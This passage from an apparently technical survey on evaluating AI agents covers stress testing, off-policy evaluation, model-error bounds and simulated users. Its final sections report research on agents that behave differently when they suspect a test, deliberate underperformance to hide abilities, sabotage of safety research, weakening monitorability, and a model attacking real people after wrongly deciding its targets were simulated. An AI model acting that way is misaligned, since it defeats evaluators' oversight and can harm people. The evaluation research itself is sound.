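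Bad levels can also hide a failure. If the agent usually deletes the database through a cleanup script that needs no password, few of the saved runs will be heading towards that kind of failure. Most estimates will then be too low, and an occasional one will be far too high.

### Searching for failures by planning over chance events

An evaluator may want an example of a failure more than an estimate of its frequency. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) presents a method that keeps the agent fixed and plans over everything else. The planner chooses the outcomes of chance events, such as which tool call fails and which error message appears, and looks for the most likely sequence that makes the agent fail. If x₁, …, x_T are these outcomes, the problem is

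$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_T} \sum_t \log p(x_t \mid h_t) \quad \text{such that the run ends in failure.}$$

Here p(x_t | h_t) is the ordinary probability of outcome x_t given the history h_t. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes the search as an MDP in which the planner chooses the environment's random outcomes and receives rewards that depend on how likely those outcomes are and whether a failure occurs. The agent can be any program, because the planner only observes how it responds.

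The planner doesn't need access to the simulator's internal state either. The 2018 work includes a tree search that controls only the seeds of the simulator's random-number generator. Another version compares two systems and looks for likely failures of one that the other avoids. An evaluator could use this to check whether an updated agent has new weaknesses. Since a hosted language model's replies may vary, the evaluator should reproduce any failure found this way before relying on it.

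For the sandbox agent that reacts to loud errors, the search finds a short sequence in which the careful fix fails, the error is loud, and the forced fix destroys the data. This sequence has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05, which is two thirds of the agent's total probability of destroying the data (0.075).

The number of failures that such a search finds doesn't measure how often the agent fails, because the planner is set up to select unlucky outcomes. An agent that hardly ever fails in ordinary use could fail in all of a hundred searches. If the agent is deterministic, the evaluator can add up the ordinary probabilities of the different failing sequences, but this gives only a lower bound on the failure rate. The route above gives a lower bound of 0.05.

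To estimate the rate itself, the evaluator can draw the chance events from altered probabilities and correct for the change, a method called *importance sampling*. Suppose careful fixes fail with probability 0.8 instead of 0.5, and forced fixes destroy the data with probability 0.8 instead of 0.2. The agent then destroys the data in 57.6% of runs. The evaluator weights each of these runs by its ordinary probability divided by its altered one. The weight is 0.05/0.32 ≈ 0.156 for failures after a loud first error and 0.025/0.256 ≈ 0.098 for failures after a quiet one. The weighted failure rate is 0.32 × 0.156 + 0.256 × 0.098 = 0.075, the correct value. *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* (2007) points out that choosing good altered probabilities can be difficult in complicated models.

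### Reusing logged runs

The same weighting can, in principle, save the evaluator from running a new agent at all. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates the score of one agent from logged runs of another. If agent b produced the logs and the evaluator wants the score of agent e, the weight of a run is

$$W = \prod_t \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid h_t)}.$$

The weighted average of the logged scores is unbiased if b has some chance of taking every action that e might take. However, each run's weight is the product of the ratios at every step. If e is 1.2 times as likely as b to take each logged action, the weight after 50 steps is 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100. A few runs with very large weights then largely determine the estimate.

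Language models make this worse because the weight also has to include the probability of the text the agent adds to its own history. If the ratio is 1.001 for each token, the weight reaches about 70 billion after 25,000 tokens.

Zhang and Jiang (2025), in *Statistical Tractability of Off-Policy Evaluation of History-Dependent Policies in POMDPs*, prove that this difficulty extends beyond importance weights to all *model-free* methods, which they define as those that query the new agent only on histories in the logs. No such method can evaluate every history-dependent agent from a number of logged runs that grows only polynomially with the length of the task, even under conditions that make this possible for memoryless agents.

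Their proof uses a simple environment. An agent moves left or right many times, and only the last move affects its score, which is 1 for left and 0 for right. The logged agent chooses every move by tossing a fair coin. Two new agents go left on every move before the last. On the last move, if all earlier moves were left, the first agent goes left and scores 1, while the second goes right and scores 0. After any history that contains a move to the right, the two agents act identically.

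An evaluator using the logs can distinguish these agents only from a run in which every earlier move was to the left. With 30 such moves, this happens about once in a billion runs. The transition model is completely known here, so the difficulty comes entirely from the information about the new agents that is missing from the logs. An evaluator who can run each agent in the known model needs only one run of each.

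If the model is unknown, the evaluator can fit one to the logs and run the new agent in it. Zhang and Jiang prove that a polynomial number of logged runs is enough in two cases, provided the logs cover the relevant situations well. In the first, each observation alone reveals enough about the hidden state. In the second, it takes several observations to reveal the state, but the agent that produced the logs was memoryless. They leave open the case where it takes several observations and the logged agent also used its history, which they suspect is intractable. Logs from language-model agents often fall into this case. The positive results also assume that the true model is among the candidates the evaluator considers.

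## When the transition model is estimated or wrong

An evaluator can calculate an agent's score exactly in a transition model that someone estimated from data or wrote by hand, but the real environment may behave differently. Suppose careful fixes in the repair sandbox really work with probability 0.45, while the evaluator's table gives 0.5. This is an easy mistake to make. An estimate based on 100 careful fixes would be off by at least 0.05 about a third of the time. The best plan (careful, careful, forced) then scores

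$$0.45 + 0.55 \times 0.45 + 0.55^2 \times 0.8 = 0.9395$$

instead of the 0.95 that backward induction gave.

### How far a wrong table can move the score

Let ε be the largest total variation distance, over all states and actions, between the model's probabilities for what follows an action and the true ones. Imagine two copies of the agent, one in the real environment and one in the model. Two distributions at distance ε share 1 − ε of their probability, so we can pair the random draws in such a way that both copies get the same outcome with probability at least 1 − ε. As long as all outcomes so far have matched, the copies have the same history and therefore the same action probabilities, so we can pair their actions as well. After H steps, the two runs are identical with probability at least (1 − ε)ᴴ. Identical runs have the same score, and if scores lie between 0 and 1, other runs differ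 by at most 1. Therefore

$$|V - \hat V| \le 1 - (1-\varepsilon)^H \le H\varepsilon,$$

where V is the agent's true expected score and V̂ its score in the model.

In the sandbox, ε is 0.05 and H is 3, so the bound is 0.15. The actual error of 0.0105 is far smaller.

The bound also holds for history-dependent agents, because the argument assumes nothing about the agent's memory, but an "outcome" must then include everything the agent sees. For example, suppose all errors are really loud, but the model makes half of them quiet. The agent that forces its second fix after a loud error then scores 0.90 instead of the calculated 0.925. The table of repair probabilities is still correct, but the distance for a careful fix is 0.25 once the outcome includes the message.

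Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, use the same overlap argument for discounted tasks with rewards of up to 1 per step. The simulation lemma, which they improve, can be useless for long tasks. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ε = 0.02, it allows an error of 198, although no score can exceed 100. Their bound is 66, and they construct a pair of environments whose scores differ by exactly that bound, so a better proof can't lower it. Large errors therefore remain possible on long tasks. For example, if an agent needs 100 steps to go right, and each has a 1% chance of a fault that the model omits, the model gives a score of 1 and the true score is 0.37.

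Most errors do less damage than this, and the evaluator can see why by adding them up step by step. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proves that the gap between the two scores equals the expected sum of one-step errors along real runs. Each one-step error is the error in the probabilities, weighted by the model's values for the states that follow. On the first move of the best plan, the model overstates the chance of a repair by 0.05, but a failed fix lowers the expected score by only 0.10, because the position with two moves left is still worth 0.90. This move therefore contributes 0.005 to the gap. The agent reaches the second move with probability 0.55, and a failure there lowers the expected score by 0.20, so that move contributes 0.0055.

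The same wrong entry can therefore matter much more for one agent than for another:

| Agent | Careful fix works with 0.50 | With 0.45 | With 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, careful, forced | 0.950 | 0.940 | 0.928 |
| Always careful | 0.875 | 0.834 | 0.784 |
| Always forced | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

The always-careful agent does worse than the always-forced one in the last column, but the same plan is best for any probability between 0 and 0.8. An evaluator with a somewhat wrong table would still identify the optimal actions, though not the exact regrets of the other actions.

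Errors in the transition model distort the probabilities of rare failures more than they distort scores. The best plan destroys the data with probability 0.0605, about a fifth higher than the 0.05 the model predicts. For a 100-step task with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the bound guarantees an estimate within 10% of the true rate only if ε is at most one in ten million.

Checking the table usually takes less data than checking the final score. A gap of 0.05 in the success rate of careful fixes reaches twice its standard error after about 400 fixes. The resulting gap of 0.0105 in the score takes about 2,100 complete runs to reach the same threshold.

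### Interval models

An evaluator who knows each transition probability only roughly can give the model a range instead of a single number, which makes it an *interval model*. At each step, backward induction then also chooses probabilities within these ranges. It puts as much probability as they allow on the worst next states to compute the worst case, or on the best next states to compute the best case.

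Suppose careful fixes work with a probability between 0.45 and 0.55, and forced fixes with one between 0.75 and 0.85.

| Choices with 3, 2 and 1 moves left | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, careful, forced | 0.924 | 0.970 |
| Careful, forced, forced | 0.863 | 0.933 |
| Careful, careful, careful | 0.834 | 0.909 |
| Forced | 0.750 | 0.850 |

The first agent is better than the second, even though their ranges overlap. Both agents face the same environment, so their scores should be compared under the same probabilities. If careful fixes work with probability p and forced ones with probability f, the first agent leads by p(1 − p)(1 − f), which is at least 0.037 here. The evaluator should therefore calculate the range of the difference as well as the range of each score. The ranges of the bottom two agents also overlap, but their order is uncertain.

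By Hoeffding's inequality, making both ranges this narrow with 95% confidence takes about 880 trials of each kind of fix. Running one agent 738 times would estimate its score to within 0.05 with the same confidence and without a model, but the evaluator would have to repeat those runs for every new agent.

Volk and colleagues applied interval models to Orchard, a board game in which players race a raven. They replaced the probability of 1/6 for each face of the die with a range from 5/36 to 7/36. The best achievable probability of winning was 0.6314 with a fair die. It rose to 0.7961 if the die favoured the players and fell to 0.4315 if it worked against them. The simple bound, Hε, is useless here because each roll can be off by up to 1/12, so the bound reaches 1 after 12 rounds, and games last at least 20.88 rounds on average.

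The ranges may still be too wide, because an interval model allows the die to have a different bias in every state, while a real die has the same bias throughout. Storm can represent this unknown bias with a symbol and derive a formula for the probability of winning. Volk and colleagues report that this formula is already very large for a simplified game with 90 states.

### Reading real work into a finite model

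In October 2026, Vatsa and Eiers tested whether realistic agent work fits into a model small enough to solve. They wanted to make agents cheaper and more reliable by solving recurring decisions once. They mainly tested this on the telecom part of the τ²-bench benchmark, in which an agent helps customers whose phones or accounts have one or more faults.

They built the model from past tasks and conversations:

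1. Simple rules, such as text patterns, read each message and tool result into a state. The state records the kind of problem, whether the agent has fixed it, anything that prevents a fix (such as a locked SIM card), and which checks remain.
2. They estimated probabilities by counting. Roaming was off for a customer abroad in 750 of 1,013 picture-messaging tasks, so this fault has a probability of 0.74. They measured the cost of a check in customer turns, and asking about travel took 1.20 turns on average.
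3. A solver ordered the checks by the probability of finding a fault per turn, within the stages set by the benchmark's troubleshooting guide. The travel question scores 0.61 and the SIM card check 0.18.
4. A controller carries out the solution. If the state doesn't determine what to send, a language model writes the message. Without a language model, the controller asks the customer to describe what is on the screen.

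They repeated this for other kinds of work, including bug reports for SymPy, a mathematics library written in Python.

| Tasks | Qwen3.8-27B alone | Controller alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom, second test set | 31 of 114 (27%) | 90 of 114 (79%) | 102 of 114 (89%) |
| Telecom, third test set | 33 of 114 (29%) | – | 109 of 114 (96%) |
| SymPy, three runs on each of 21 issues | 14 of 63 (22%) | – | 19 of 63 (30%) |

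The two telecom test sets used different controllers because Vatsa and Eiers corrected the most common failures after each test. On SymPy, the improvement wasn't statistically significant, and a simple rule that stops the agent at its first passing test also solved 19. The hard part of the SymPy work is writing the code, and the controller's state determined the content of only 15% to 22% of the agent's turns.

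The telecom result shows that a few facts are enough to act well, but it is weak evidence that the estimated probabilities are right. When the controller made its checks in random order, it still solved 97 tasks on the second test set, compared with 102 in the solved order. Most of the gain came from making every check. In 73 of the 81 tasks that Qwen failed alone on the third test set, it handed the customer to a human when the controller would still have had a move.

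Wrong probabilities matter more when they change a decision. Vatsa and Eiers also built a controller for failed software tests at Mozilla. It undoes a code change if the probability that the change caused the failure is above 0.75. On validation data, the controller's most confident predictions were right only 72% of the time, so it was undoing changes that it should have referred to a person. Correcting this overconfidence lowered the cost per failure from $16.18 to $14.16.

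### From a solved workflow to an evaluation

The controller's decisions depended on only 69 different states in 1,721 telecom training conversations, and the last 179 conversations added none, which is encouraging for an evaluator. With 95% confidence, fewer than 3/179, or 1.7%, of similar conversations would reach a new state. In the tests, 2 of 965 did.

Such a percentage can be used in the error bound as δ, the probability that the agent ever reaches a situation outside the model. The calculated score is then off by at most δ + Hε. *Off-policy evaluation for MDPs with unknown structure* (2015) proves a bound with two terms of this kind and requires the model to be accurate only for the policy being evaluated.

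However, the 69 states describe only the controller's decisions. The controller makes its checks in a fixed order, so it needs to record only the next check on the list. A language model can make them in any order, so an evaluator has to record which ones it has made in order to predict what happens next. This record took 2,664 different values in the training conversations, and new values were still appearing at the end. More than half of the test conversations reached a value not seen in training. The 14 checks have only 16,384 possible combinations, which a planner can easily handle, but most combinations would have too little data to estimate probabilities by counting alone.

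Reading errors also matter more to an evaluator than to a controller. About 10% of the checks that the rules recorded had not happened, and the rules missed 12.5% of the checks that had. A controller can often recover from such an error by asking again, but an evaluator who counts transitions between misread states gets wrong probabilities, and therefore an error in the calculated score.

Logs can also be incomplete, as in the Mozilla experiment. Comparing controllers fairly requires knowing what would have happened if someone had rerun each failed test, but often nobody did. Only 169 of the 1,173 failures had all the necessary outcomes. On those, the controller cost $14.16 per failure and a simple rule cost $13.23, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The controller was cheaper when Vatsa and Eiers simulated the missing outcomes, but they don't count this as evidence because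 a simulation can favour the controller.

### When another language model is part of the environment

In the telecom tests, language models also played the customers. Each customer has its own transcript, so the environment's state must include everything the customer has read and written. The customer's reply also depends on the agent's exact wording, so the action is a whole message instead of an item on a short list. Nobody can write down the transition probabilities for every combination of transcript and message, so the evaluator has to estimate them by querying the customer model repeatedly with the same transcript or by running whole conversations. An interval model helps little unless the evaluator can limit the customer's behaviour, because otherwise the worst case is a customer who never gives a useful answer.

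The choice of model to play the customer can change the results considerably. Qwen3.8-27B alone solved 31 of the 114 tasks in the second telecom test set when another copy of Qwen played the customer. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the customer, it solved 45 of 64 tasks from the same set, at least 14 of which it had not solved before. The improvement from the controller also shrank, from 62 percentage points to 28. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate differed by up to 9 points between customer models on a related benchmark.

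Real customers differ from simulated ones too. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users, all playing the customer with the same agent, on 165 tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. The simulated users gave complete information early and seldom objected to the agent's mistakes, so the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. More capable language models weren't reliably better at imitating people.

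To measure the effect on scores, Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and compared the agent's success rates with simulated and real users at each level. In their main results, the average gap ranged from about 10 to 22 percentage points, depending on the simulator. The average gap between different groups of people was 8 points, so the best simulators were nearly as close to people as people were to one another on this measure. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated users made an agent look too weak on hard tasks and too strong on moderately difficult ones, so an evaluator can't correct the scores by subtracting a constant.

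### From the sandbox to real use

A model can omit actions that are available in reality, even if its probabilities are accurate. A real server might have a third option that the sandbox lacks, such as restoring yesterday's backup. The calculated optimum may be too low, because an agent that restores the backup could do better than 0.95. Or the extra option might be dangerous, such as switching off the backups to save space. If an agent would use it in 2% of real runs, the calculated score could be off by up to 0.02, but sandbox tests can't measure that percentage because the option doesn't exist there.

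Vatsa and Eiers tested a milder version of this problem with 60 telecom tasks, each with a kind of fault missing from the training data. With their first controller, Qwen solved 42 (70%), compared with 94 of 114 (82%) on ordinary tasks. The controller could still find the new faults because the troubleshooting guide already listed a check for each one. Faults outside the guide would have been a harder test.

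According to the survey by Li and colleagues, methods for checking whether an agent environment works correctly are well established, but research on how closely environments resemble the real situations they represent is underdeveloped.

### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may also behave differently because it suspects a test. Suppose a sandbox agent follows the best plan when it thinks someone is evaluating it, and otherwise forces its first fix. The evaluator calculates 0.95, but the agent scores 0.80 in use, even if the transition table is right. Let α be the largest total variation distance, at any step, between the agent's action probabilities in the test and in use. The earlier argument then bounds the error by H(ε + α), but the evaluator can't learn α from the test alone.

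Monitoring the agent in use would help, but this is becoming harder. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines new models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has looked for awareness of tests in its own audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that analysis of the models' internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema points out that these percentages don't show whether the models behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. A model might also deliberately do badly to hide an ability, a possibility Anthropic raises in a risk report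 covered by Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

One way to estimate the effect is to run the matched-state test on transcripts with and without signs that the agent is being tested. This works only if the agent believes the version without those signs is real, and an agent is unlikely to mistake a 4 × 4 grid of ice for real work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) used a more realistic setting, a simulated AI laboratory where the model works as a research assistant. It studied whether models sabotage safety research there and whether they can tell evaluation from deployment.

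The opposite mistake, treating real targets as simulated, can be worse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unrelated to its task during a cybersecurity test. In replications, the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, even if the model mentions in its reasoning that nothing is real.

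### What small environments can still isolate

An evaluator can find out what causes a behaviour in a small environment that doesn't resemble real use. If an agent in the matched-state test forces more fixes after a loud error than after a quiet one, the message caused the difference. The evaluator learns this by querying the agent and uses the transition table only to calculate how much the behaviour reduces performance, so an error in the table doesn't affect the finding. In a realistic environment, louder errors would often come with more serious faults, and the evaluator couldn't easily separate their effects.

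Comparisons between agents can also be more robust than the scores themselves. The controller helped Qwen with both simulated customers, although the improvement with one was less than half the improvement with the other. A comparison can still reverse, so the evaluator should calculate how wrong the table would have to be to reverse it. In the sandbox, the best plan beats "careful, forced, forced" as long as each kind of fix sometimes works and sometimes fails. But the always-careful agent loses its lead over the always-forced agent if careful fixes work less than 41.5% of the time.
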